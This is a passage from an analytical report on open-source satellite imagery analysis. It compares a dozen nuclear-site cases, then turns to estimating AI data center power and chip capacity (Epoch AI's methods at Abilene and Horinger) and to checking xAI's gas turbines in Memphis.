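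Bill Greer, who once worked at Maxar, helped found a nonprofit called Common Space to launch a satellite for humanitarian groups and journalists. Common Space needs money and a base outside American control. Rudich gives 2028 as the launch date for independent satellites of this kind. The Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat satellite and told NASA to study handing the work to commercial companies.

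## What the nuclear cases have in common

The table compares twelve of the nuclear cases. In several, no inspector has been inside the site, so even the best later evidence falls short of ground truth.

| Case | First lead | Claim | Later evidence | Time from claim to evidence | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, 2002 | Exile group | Enrichment plant | Inspectors saw centrifuges | 10 weeks | More public attention; inspectors were already planning a visit |
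| Khushab, 2006 | Unclear; perhaps officials | Reactor of more than 1,000 MWt | US officials confirmed a reactor but said it was far smaller | Days; power still unmeasured | Alarmed opponents of the India deal, which passed |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Israeli raid and leaks | Possible reactor | Photographs from inside, then inspections | 6 months; about 19 years | None before the raid |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall, 2010 | None | None; analysts missed it | North Korea showed it to Hecker | 19 months after work began | None from images |
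| China's tunnels, 2011 | Pentagon request; Chinese military statement | Perhaps 3,000 warheads | No ground truth; Pentagon estimate in the low 600s for 2024 | Still open | Congress ordered a report on the tunnels |
| Hasakah, 2011 | Kuwaiti newspaper; IAEA investigators | Suspected enrichment plant | The engineer who built it described a spinning mill | Weeks | Calls for inspections |
| Parchin, 2012 | IAEA report citing a member state | Iran was removing evidence | Inspectors found an empty, renovated building; archive photographs reportedly show a test chamber | More than 3 years; 6 years | Long diplomatic dispute; the nuclear deal went ahead |
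| Lavizan-3, 2015 | Exile group | Secret enrichment site | A visitor confirmed a maker of identity documents | About a week | Little visible effect |
| Kangson, 2018 | Unclear; an American official supported the claim | Possible enrichment plant | State photographs and the IAEA's assessment; no inspection | 6 years | No clear effect |
| Sakkanmol, 2018 | Press reports and defectors | Undeclared missile base; a newspaper added "deception" | Governments said they already knew of the bases | Days | Trump and Kim met again |
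| China's silos, 2021 | Pentagon warnings | About 320 silos | Strategic Command all but confirmed them; the Pentagon later said over 100 were loaded | Weeks; 4 years | Support for new American weapons |
| Isfahan, 2025–26 | IAEA records | Uranium probably still in the tunnels | None; Iran kept inspectors out | Still open | Unclear |

These cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, so they can't be used to estimate how often this kind of analysis is wrong. People remember them because the sites mattered or because someone made an embarrassing mistake. Academic studies have the same problem. *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics* (Müller 2023) compares the silo discoveries with the use of satellite images in Russia's war against Ukraine, and acknowledges that both are "in some sense, extreme."

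Nobody appears to have computed an error rate for the field. Researchers have tested how accurately people and software classify sites in prepared sets of images, but those sites have already been identified. To compute an error rate for published claims, someone would have to list every site that a group named over, say, ten years, record how confident the group was, and find out what each site really was. Inspectors have never seen most of these sites, and they tend to visit the ones that already look suspicious.

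The result would also depend on what one counts. The silo discoveries count as three correct identifications if the unit is a field, or about 320 if it is a silo. A rate based on published claims would leave out sites that analysts missed, as they missed Al Kibar before the raid.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

In at least nine of the twelve cases, somebody had pointed to a place or a subject before outside analysts found anything. Nobody told Lewis and Eveleth where to look for silos, but Müller notes that Lewis had asked Eveleth to check a "rumor that has been going around Washington" about a large Chinese buildup. In both clear misses, Al Kibar and the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, outsiders had no tip about the location.

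The missile training area at Jilantai is a partial exception, since Kristensen found it from a video on Chinese state television. Korda writes that his team had followed such "breadcrumbs" from Chinese state media for years. Governments can also leave such clues on purpose. In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket in the few minutes when a commercial satellite was overhead. *Raising standards*, a 2019 article by Puccioni and Ashdown for Jane's Intelligence Review, suggests that North Korea may have timed the launch for publicity. With only one launch, the timing could also have been a coincidence.

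Tips can be wrong, as Lavizan-3 and Hasakah showed. They also affect which sites outsiders examine, and exile groups and governments have their own reasons for wanting some sites found.

Construction is usually easier to identify in satellite images than operation. The open pits at Natanz and the domes over China's silos were both visible signs of construction. The Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening nuclear test ban monitoring and verification* found continued maintenance and occasional modernization at four nuclear test sites, but no sign of an imminent test. The analysis could not rule out very small explosions or subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction.

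Reactors are the main exception, because a running reactor gives off heat. In 2013, warm water from a cooling line showed that North Korea's small plutonium reactor was probably operating. Construction can also be hard to see, as when North Korea built its first centrifuge hall inside an existing factory. Even a clear picture of a building site can mislead. The Institute could measure the metal ring at Khushab but apparently misjudged what it was.

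Claims about what a site is have generally been more reliable than claims about how much it can produce or what its owner intends. The Institute correctly identified Natanz and Khushab but overestimated the output of Natanz and the power of the reactor at Khushab. CSIS correctly located the North Korean missile bases, but the newspaper wrongly accused North Korea of deception.

Analysts have estimated quantities fairly well, however, when they could count or measure something visible. The Institute's figure of about 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz matched Iran's plans, and Korda and Kristensen made a good estimate of the number of silos at Hami from the outline of the grid. The large errors came when analysts multiplied a measurement by a guess about something they could not see, such as the output of one centrifuge or the number of warheads per mile of tunnel.

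Officials wrongly suspected that a cotton mill at Hasakah was an enrichment plant. 38 North's careful argument that the building at Kangson was a machine shop now looks wrong too. Both judgments came from comparing a plain industrial building with enrichment plants elsewhere.

Disputes have mostly ended when someone got inside the site, found documents or admitted something. IAEA inspectors established what Natanz was, and a telephone call to the engineer who had built the mill at Hasakah settled the dispute there. More images seldom help, because they show the same roof. They may also be unavailable. In 2026 Planet released images of parts of the Middle East only after case-by-case approval, according to CSIS's *Responding to OSINT*.

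Images did settle whether China's suspected silos were wind turbines, once the builders removed the domes and exposed the hatches. Lavizan-3 is a less clear exception. Defense One credits Lewis's team with showing within a week that the exiles' evidence was false. The undisturbed ground was strong evidence, but the team also had the visitor's account. The company also had employees on LinkedIn, though that proves little, since a front company can have real staff.

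Getting inside does not always end a dispute either, as Parchin showed.

### Experiments on public opinion

Erik Lin-Greenberg of MIT and Theo Milonopoulos tested whether a private satellite image changes what people think of a president and his policies. They ran two experiments in surveys of 2,067 Americans in January 2020. Lin-Greenberg describes the design in *Information Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides.

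In one experiment, respondents read that the president had announced a rival country was speeding up its nuclear weapons work and preparing to test a missile that could hit the United States. Each respondent then read that one of three organizations (the CIA, Planet Labs or the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank) had released images of the rival's nuclear and missile sites. The images either confirmed or contradicted the president's statement. Because the researchers varied only the source of the images and what they showed, they could attribute differences between groups of respondents to those two things.

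In the first experiment, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos expected images that confirmed the president's statements to make people trust those statements more and back his proposals, and images that contradicted them to have the opposite effect. They also expected an image from a private source to move opinion at least as much as the same image from the government. In the second experiment, they expected images that revealed something nobody in government had acknowledged to increase support for more assertive policies.

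Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, report that commercial satellite images can shift public opinion. Depending on what the images show, they can strengthen or weaken the effect of similar information from the government. In Good Authority, the researchers wrote that the images can build public pressure for or against confrontational policies.

Respondents' opinions of the sources may help explain the result. They rated American intelligence agencies as more capable than think tanks or commercial firms (3.77 on a five-point scale, against 3.31 and 3.29), but also as more politicized (3.16 on a four-point scale, against 2.85 and 2.89). An image from a private source may therefore influence people even if the CIA has a better one.

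The experiments are good evidence that such an effect can occur, but weaker evidence of how large it is in a real crisis. The survey underrepresented Hispanic people and people with incomes of $75,000 or more, and overrepresented veterans. The rival country was hypothetical. The story didn't name the president, but Donald Trump was in office at the time, so some answers may reflect opinions of him.

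A bigger difference from the real cases is that the survey told respondents whether the images confirmed the president's statement. People who followed the Parchin dispute saw two groups of experts draw opposite conclusions from the same images. In the Sakkanmol case, readers learned of the findings from a headline that was stronger than the analysts' own conclusions. The survey also measured opinions rather than decisions.

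### Informing policy or arming one side

A finding informs policy when people who want different policies can use it to check their beliefs, but some findings only help one side argue for a position it already held. The Chinese silo discoveries had some of both effects.

Both sides in the American debate accepted that the silos were real. According to Müller, the Federation and Lewis's center, which traditionally favor nuclear restraint, used their findings to warn against an arms race and argue for arms control. In March 2022 Admiral Richard told Congress that commercial images had revealed three missile fields, and argued that they vindicated his earlier warnings. Müller concludes that the analysts gave the debate new momentum but could not control it. He also finds that the discoveries helped the American government justify modernizing its nuclear forces, although the modernization was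 under way before anyone found the silos.

China did not change its program or join the debate. Hu Xijin, the editor of the Global Times, called Lewis an "amateur" and urged Beijing to neither confirm nor deny the silos. In January 2022 the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry declined to confirm them, but said satellite images were a poor basis for estimating the size of China's arsenal. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Federation had given a similar warning.

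The Khushab estimate had a more one-sided effect. A second Pakistani reactor was relevant to anyone voting on the India deal, but the figure of 40 to 50 bombs a year mainly helped the deal's opponents, and it was probably wrong. The "deception" headline likewise helped people who already opposed the talks with North Korea. In both cases the analysts had found something real, but the claims that caused alarm had the least support in the images.

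None of the twelve cases offers good evidence that images alone changed a government's decision. The India deal passed, and the Iran deal went ahead despite the questions about Parchin. Perhaps the clearest official response to an outside study came when Congress ordered a report on China's tunnels, but the outside study's warhead estimate was far too high. Analysts may help most when they discredit a false claim, as they did with Lavizan-3, but policy may not visibly change as a result.

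In her master's thesis, *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order*, Al-Sayed (2024) makes the broader criticism that nongovernmental monitoring helps legitimize the most powerful nuclear states. The choice of targets gives her some support. Of the twelve cases in the table, all but Pakistan concern adversaries or rivals of the United States. American law also restricted the sharpness of commercial images of Israel until July 2020, which made it harder to study a country that has never acknowledged its nuclear weapons.

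The Federation does count American warheads, and the lack of a published finding about Israel doesn't make a finding about Iran less true. But people who hear mostly about their government's adversaries may get a distorted idea of who is building weapons.

### How analysts try to govern themselves

According to Puccioni and Ashdown, military and intelligence analysts train for several months, and a second person normally has to check their work before it goes out. Many analysts outside government have no such training or review. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and some work for competing organizations. A secrecy agreement may prevent a former government analyst who notices an error from correcting it publicly. Analysts can therefore publish mistakes with few consequences for themselves.

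In July 2019 the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American foundation, and the Open Nuclear Network held a workshop on these problems in Boulder, Colorado. The participants included people from Lewis's center, CSIS, the Federation, Bellingcat and several satellite companies. Most said they regularly thought about the ethics of their work, according to the Stanley Center's *The Gray Spectrum*. But when asked in a survey to rate the resources available to help with ethical decisions, they overwhelmingly answered that they knew of none.

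They proposed a code of ethics and a network in which analysts would review each other's work before publication. They also suggested an ombudsman to investigate complaints and teams of fact-checkers to rebut bad analysis quickly. But review takes time, and journalists and officials want answers within hours. Analysts would also have to show unpublished findings to rivals who might publish first. The Stanley Center acknowledged that there is little evidence that codes of ethics improve behavior, and some participants worried that a code could end up being used mainly for branding.

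Much of the discussion was about when not to publish. In March 2011, two days after the tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, an analyst obtained a satellite image of the reactors and concluded that the damage was much worse than the size of the official evacuation zone implied. She believed she might be the only person with the image, and she had four hours to decide whether to publish it. Publishing could have helped residents protect themselves, but it could also have caused panic and hindered rescuers. She sent the information privately to contacts in several governments and nongovernmental organizations. It reached people who could act, but residents still had to rely on officials who she thought had understated the danger.

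Melissa Hanham, who later became deputy director of the Open Nuclear Network, analyzed photographs of a round device that was supposedly a nuclear warhead. She estimated its size and studied the wires and panels on its surface, but decided not to publish her measurements or her comparison with other warheads (Hanham and Shin (2020), in *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*). She feared the details might help someone design a weapon. As a result, other experts could not check her analysis.

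Analysts can also lose a useful signature by publishing it. After Western media reported on the warm water from North Korea's reactor in 2013, North Korea tried to hide the cooling line. Workshop participants described similar dilemmas over images that could reveal troop locations. The locations of AI data centers raise a related security question.

The evidence on how well analysts follow their own standards is patchy, and their record on stating their confidence is mixed. The Institute called the building at Al Kibar a "possible" reactor, and the Federation kept calling the Chinese silos "suspected" or "probable" after the evidence had become strong. But the Institute did not at first explain its power estimate for Khushab.

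Whether a mistake gets corrected depends on the analyst who made it. James Acton publicly admitted that he was wrong about the missing ventilation stack at Al Kibar, but the Institute's 2016 paper on Khushab did not mention the Institute's old estimate.

The Open Nuclear Network went furthest after the workshop, committing itself to a code of conduct that its employees must follow to keep their jobs. Hanham and Shin describe plans for internal review, for trusted outsiders to challenge findings before publication, and for handling disagreements among staff. These rules bind only that organization, and no ombudsman or code for the whole field appears to have followed.

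The call for training has had more effect. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a weeklong course in Washington for more than two dozen new analysts, according to its *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*. The first day covered judging sources and recognizing one's own biases, and the Stanley Center taught a session on ethics. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether analysts with such training, or groups with a code, make fewer errors or correct them sooner.

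## Mapping AI data centers from satellite images

The nearest counterpart to the nuclear analysts is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes a free database of large AI data centers. Like the Institute and the Federation, it buys satellite images, searches public documents and uses what is visible from outside to estimate what a site can do. But Epoch keeps one constantly updated list and publishes its formulas and error ranges. The companies it tracks are also less secretive than nuclear programs, and usually announce their biggest data centers.

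Most of Epoch's money comes from donors, above all Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a grant of $2.74 million in March 2026 for a "Public Data Center Tracker" and $22.7 million for general support that October. Individuals have given smaller amounts, and Epoch also sells custom research. Coefficient Giving also funds work on the risks of advanced AI, and some proposals in that field depend on outsiders being able to track computing power. It therefore has some interest in the tracker succeeding, though anyone can download and check the data.

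### Abilene, from tip to chips

Epoch AI, like the nuclear analysts, usually starts with a tip. For example, the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, was already in an older Epoch database that relied mainly on company statements and news reports. Epoch's *Methodology* describes similar leads for other sites.

Analysts may have only a county to search. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana, much as the domes at Hami had matched those at Jilantai. Analysts also sometimes find sites by accident. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of a Meta data center, they found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

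Free Sentinel-2 images of Abilene showed roughly when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. To see individual fans, Epoch needs images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better, which it buys from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. A data center looks much like a warehouse or factory from above, so Epoch identifies it by the combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In the sharper images of Abilene, the analysts saw rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and recognized them as air-cooled chillers.

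They then looked for documents. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators and gas turbines, and the applications often give the number and capacity of the machines. Companies often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can indicate its peak power. Epoch warns that this method is less reliable at the largest sites. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, had also published that site's power capacity and number of chips.

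Epoch made six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW. The estimates agree fairly closely for such different methods, but not all of them are independent measurements, because some began with company statements.

When a company has not disclosed its chips, Epoch gets from cooling equipment to computing capacity in three steps:

- IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat
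- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × an allowance for the rest of the equipment)
- H100-equivalents = number of chips × speed of one chip ÷ speed of an H100

If Epoch AI knows how many chips a data center has, it works backward from that number to calculate the power, a method it considers more trustworthy. Its public directory, *Data Centers*, lists Abilene with 824 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 1,019,000 H100 chips.

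### How large the errors are

Analysts can read only some of these numbers directly from an image, mainly the counts of cooling units and fans. Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its footprint and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption."

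Epoch's best check of its method comes from a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model used these details to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures are very close, but the comparison tests only the first step, estimating cooling capacity. The permit did not show how much of that capacity Google used or which chips were in the building.

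Epoch AI gives several error ranges for this method:

- In two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect.
- In cases where it had some other figure to compare with, such as power calculated from the number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.
- It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.
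- According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's actual capacity could be up to twice or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it.

The 77 to 118 percent range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Epoch acknowledges that the largest error was higher at first, and that it adjusted the model partly to fit those same reference cases. A fairer test would use sites that Epoch didn't use to adjust the model. The factor of 1.4 is more useful. For a site that Epoch estimates at 100 MW, it gives a range of about 71 to 140 MW, and one site in five should fall outside its range.

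These ranges are also valid only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. Epoch once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat than cooling towers of the same size. The Institute apparently made a similar mistake at Khushab, where it took a metal ring for a reactor vessel. Epoch's mistake was easier to correct because it could compare the result with other data centers and find out what the machines were.

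Some buildings have no obvious fans outside for the model to measure. Amazon's standard design is one example, though it can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less common because newer chips produce more heat in the same space.

The second step adds a separate error, because Epoch usually has to guess the type of chip. It looks at which chips the owner was acquiring and assumes they went into use about three months after they were sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. The directory's figures work out to about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Abilene, but only about 790 at Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong chips could therefore be off by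 more than half.

Circular reasoning is also a risk. Epoch estimates some companies' chip holdings from their data centers, and it bases its estimate for xAI on its own analysis of xAI's sites. If it then used that estimate to calculate the number of chips at the same sites, it would be confirming its own assumption. Epoch says it avoids this by using only the independent parts of its data on chip owners.

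Even a correct figure in H100-equivalents measures only peak speed at one kind of arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also uses H100-equivalents, notes that the unit ignores memory and software, which affect how useful a chip is. Data centers also rarely run at their limit, and Epoch estimates that their average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

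### Which sites are missing

Epoch AI started the database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that these sites had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 percent of what chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch's estimate for November 6 was 45 percent, and a later version of the directory lists 99 sites with a total of 15,700 MW of IT power.

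The percentage is much less certain than the number of sites. Epoch gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent for the November figure, so the database may be missing anywhere from 22 to 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The rise from 44 to 45 percent is far too small to be meaningful. The range is wide partly because nobody publishes the world total. Epoch estimates it from chip sales, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains that the sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because companies often don't disclose exact sales.

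Epoch's rules for choosing sites account for some of the missing share. Epoch prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centers below 100 MW are therefore missing, and Epoch acknowledges that together they could hold significant computing capacity. It has also missed sites that do not appear in any news report, rumor or existing database. Coverage is weaker outside the United States, although Epoch now accepts smaller sites abroad to compensate. Many places publish few permits online, which makes it hard to learn what a company plans to build.

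Most of the missing capacity is therefore probably in ordinary smaller or older data centers rather than in giant secret ones. But Epoch has not shown this, and the size of the gap is not enough to determine which kinds of data centers account for it. The 99 sites are not a random sample, so the rest may not share their features.

At least one news story confused the share of AI computing capacity that Epoch had found with the share it had missed. In *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, an article for TechSpot, Jacobs described facilities too obscure for any news report or database to mention and wrote that "this hidden subset" made up roughly 15 percent of AI computing capacity. Epoch had actually found roughly 15 percent and missed about 85 percent. Readers would have concluded that a handful of researchers had already mapped almost everything. As with the North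 Korean missile bases, the analysts had stated the limits of their work, and the error arose when others reported it.

Rankings of the largest sites also depend on what counts as one site. Epoch groups buildings with the same owner or operator if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart. SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells its own satellite-based model to businesses, groups buildings over wider areas. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis's two largest sites were clusters of Google campuses around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, which also do ordinary cloud computing. SemiAnalysis put the Columbus cluster above 1,000 MW, with only about half of that for AI. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the Omaha site at 237 MW, less than a third of Abilene's figure.

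### Revisions and forecasts

The figures change quickly. In late 2026 one version of the directory listed 946 MW for Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. That put it second to New Carlisle. Within days, Epoch AI raised the figure to 1,246 MW, which made Colossus 2 the largest in the world by power. Its listed computing capacity rose from 1.11 million to 1.48 million H100-equivalents. Between the same two versions, the figure for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio rose from below 473 MW to 676 MW.

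An increase like this can mean that more of a site has started running or that Epoch has corrected an earlier estimate, and the totals alone don't show which. The difference matters to anyone checking a company's claim against the database, because a claim that exceeded Epoch's figure last week may have been correct at the time.

Epoch's forecasts are easier to judge. In November 2025, it expected five sites to pass 1,000 MW of total power during 2026, the last of them in July. Total power includes cooling and other overhead, and Epoch normally estimates it as 1.2 times IT power at the biggest technology companies' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere. By late 2026, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed 1,000 MW on IT power alone. Abilene had probably passed it too, with about 1,150 MW of total power by Epoch's usual multipliers. By the same method, Prometheus, expected to pass in May, was only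 at about 810 MW. Microsoft's site near Atlanta, a borderline case expected to pass in March, was at about 760 MW.

Three of the five forecasts got at least the year right, and two were two months too early. Epoch had also forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in 2026, which is within about 5 percent of its latest figure. These comparisons check Epoch's earlier estimates against its later ones, so they test how well it predicts construction schedules but not how well it measures power. Schedules are hard to predict partly because permits describe companies' plans, which often change. Work on the second phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin, for instance, stopped for a time in 2025.

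### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Chinese data centers are harder for Epoch to analyze because it has fewer documents about them. In November 2026, Epoch published an estimate for a data center that the Chinese technology company Huawei runs in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Huawei had announced the project, so Epoch did not have to find it. The surrounding area is a government-backed computing center with 62 data center projects at various stages, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026).

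Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. Builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Epoch left the northern zone out of its estimate because, unlike the other two, it did not get the dense cooling equipment typical of AI data centers.

Epoch then estimated when each building began operating by looking for signs that its cooling was running. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces in the image. Epoch saw these traces on Building 1 in June 2025, and in March 2026 it saw what looked like water vapor above the same building's towers. Building 4 also had towers by then, but there was no vapor and a crane was still overhead. Epoch didn't count that building as operational until May 2026, after seeing moving fans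 and cars parked outside. It counted Building 5 as operational in August.

The fans are good evidence that the cooling is on, but they don't show how many servers it is cooling. An operator might run the cooling to test the equipment, and Epoch saw the traces on only some of the fans. Parked cars are weaker evidence because they could belong to builders or security guards. When Epoch counts a building as operational, it adds the building's whole estimated capacity to the site's total. Building 5 accounts for 83 of the 170 MW, so almost half the current figure depends on a judgment from images taken that August.

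Epoch could check the power estimate against the capacity of the substation and backup generators. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch found a capacity of 286 MW for the four densely cooled buildings, including one that was not yet running. This is probably total power, since the expected IT power listed for the four in the directory is 216 MW. The substation could supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, which are close enough to 286 MW to make a large error unlikely. Even correct figures would not match exactly, because a substation may have room for future buildings and generators may not cover the whole load.

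The number and type of chips are much less certain. According to Xataka, Epoch estimated that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch inferred the types from Huawei's sales and the usual delay before chips go into use. A 910C has about 76 percent of the speed of an H100, so the newer chips account for about 80,000 of the site's 81,000 H100-equivalents.

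Huawei could have supplied that many. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that the company would ship 653,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025 alone, about six times the number at Horinger. This shows only that the estimate is possible, because Huawei also sells chips to other companies and satellite images can't show where they went.

Epoch also had to assume how full the buildings are. It used the rack occupancy reported for the whole Horinger area, about 76 percent. (The match with the 910C's relative speed is a coincidence.) The area includes data centers for banks and telephone companies, which may fill at a different rate from Huawei's. If every rack at the site were full, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents rather than 81,000.

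Official figures for the area allow a rough comparison. ABC Color reports that local authorities count 146,000 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) of AI computing capacity in all of Horinger. Epoch's estimate for Huawei's site alone is higher, at 160,000 petaflops, possibly because the two figures count different operations. Epoch counts operations on 8-bit numbers. If the authorities count operations on 16-bit numbers, of which chips typically do only about half as many per second, Huawei's site would come to about 80,000 petaflops, or a little over half the area's total, which is plausible.

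Epoch concluded that Horinger had only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. After the latest increase for Colossus 2, the figure is about 5.5 percent. Even if Epoch was wrong about the chips and Horinger has twice the estimated capacity, it would still have only about a ninth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Xataka concludes more broadly that China is short of chips rather than electricity. Horinger does get far less computing capacity per megawatt, about 480 H100-equivalents compared with 1,240 at Abilene. But this ratio depends mostly on the chips and occupancy that Epoch assumed, so the satellite images can't confirm it. The published performance of Huawei's chips and estimates of how many the company can make are better evidence of a shortage.

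A data center's capacity is also a poor measure of how much its chips are used. The technology company Tencent estimates that average use of AI chips in Chinese computing centers is below 30 percent, according to Chinese press reports cited by ABC Color. If that is true at Horinger, most of the chips may be idle much of the time, even while the fans are turning.

Epoch's forecast for the site depends still more on assumptions. Epoch expects the site to have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after two more buildings open. For one of them, it started from a report that the building could hold 100,000 Ascend 950 chips, chose a version of the chip based on when it should be available, and reduced the number of chips to 76 percent of the reported figure. Epoch labels the forecast an estimate and treats a report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings as unconfirmed.

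### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments might regulate computing power, doubted that satellite images could do much to track its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, they thought it was hard to determine from an image how many chips a data center has, what type they are, or how much power it consumes.

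According to the Federation's report, satellite images can't show chips directly but are still valuable for checking construction and visible equipment, and for roughly estimating capacity. The report's author is a trained imagery analyst who had helped build Epoch's database, so this is an insider's assessment. But the report also describes images as better for following construction than operations, and as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because many of the buildings look too ordinary.

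Epoch's analysis of Horinger supports Heim and Pilz's doubts about determining the number and type of chips from images. Epoch estimated both from sales data and assumptions, and a different assumption about occupancy alone would raise the result by almost a third. Heim and Pilz seem too pessimistic about estimating how much power a site could use, since Epoch's estimates have usually been close in the cases it could check. But they are right that an image can't show how much power a site actually consumes.

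The Federation suggested two ways to learn more. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how the builders have laid out the floor for rows of racks, much as the open pits at Natanz revealed the size of the centrifuge halls, and this could give a rough limit on the amount of equipment. Heat sensors might help show how heavily the equipment is used. In March 2026 a British company, SatVu, launched a satellite that can measure heat with a resolution of 3.5 meters, far sharper than the 100-meter Landsat image that showed a warm patch at Yongbyon. Analysts might be able to use it to tell a busy data hall from an idle one, but not to identify which chips were producing the heat.

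## Checking company claims in Memphis and Ajman

Outsiders can check a company's claims about what stands outside a data center, though they usually have to guess which chips are inside. In Memphis, opponents of an xAI data center compared aerial photographs of its gas turbines with a permit application. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, an analyst compared satellite images with a developer's construction announcements. The images were clear in both cases, but it was harder to determine what counted as a "temporary" turbine in Memphis and what the developer in Ajman meant by "steel structures."

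### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

In June 2024, xAI announced its first Memphis data center, now called Colossus 1, and soon began installing gas turbines there to generate electricity. Residents noticed the turbines, and that August the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents of the project, asked the county health department for any permits. The department had none, according to the center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock.

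The Law Center then commissioned a flight with help from the organization SouthWings. A photograph from March 31, 2025, which the Law Center released on April 9, showed 35 turbines.

The photographer was in an airplane, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that a satellite image could have shown the same thing. The turbines that xAI later used in Mississippi are about 30 meters long, or 60 pixels in an image with 50-centimeter resolution. The Law Center used a satellite image for a later count. As in most of the nuclear cases, someone on the ground had already pointed out the site.

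The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, responded that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. An ordinary photograph could not confirm or refute this, because an idle turbine looks much like a working one. The Law Center arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, and in late April it released images showing that more than 30 turbines were hot. The images captured only one moment and could not show how much power each turbine was producing. Some turbines could also have started up after the mayor spoke, but if 20 had been idle, most of those were running by the second flight.

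### What the permit allowed

xAI had no permit for any of the 35 turbines when the plane flew over, although several accounts describe them as 20 more than its permit allowed. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* reported in April 2025 that xAI already had permission for 15, and the Federation's study says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. Both appear to be wrong. The county had no permits on file in August 2024, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the health department did not approve it until July 2, 2025.

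The county said xAI didn't need a permit as long as the turbines were temporary. It classified them as "nonroad engines," a category with less oversight, and xAI said it was following all local and federal rules, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long taken the opposite view. The photographs showed how many turbines there were but not which side was right about the law, and that determined whether all 35 turbines broke the permit rules or none did.

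On June 17, 2025, the civil rights organization NAACP, represented by the Southern Environmental Law Center, gave xAI notice that it intended to sue. The Law Center says that xAI then removed all the unpermitted turbines. The removal took at least two weeks, since a satellite image from July 1 showed at least 24 turbines still there, according to the Law Center (2025). By October 19 the Federation's author could see 12, fewer than the 15 that xAI was by then allowed to run.

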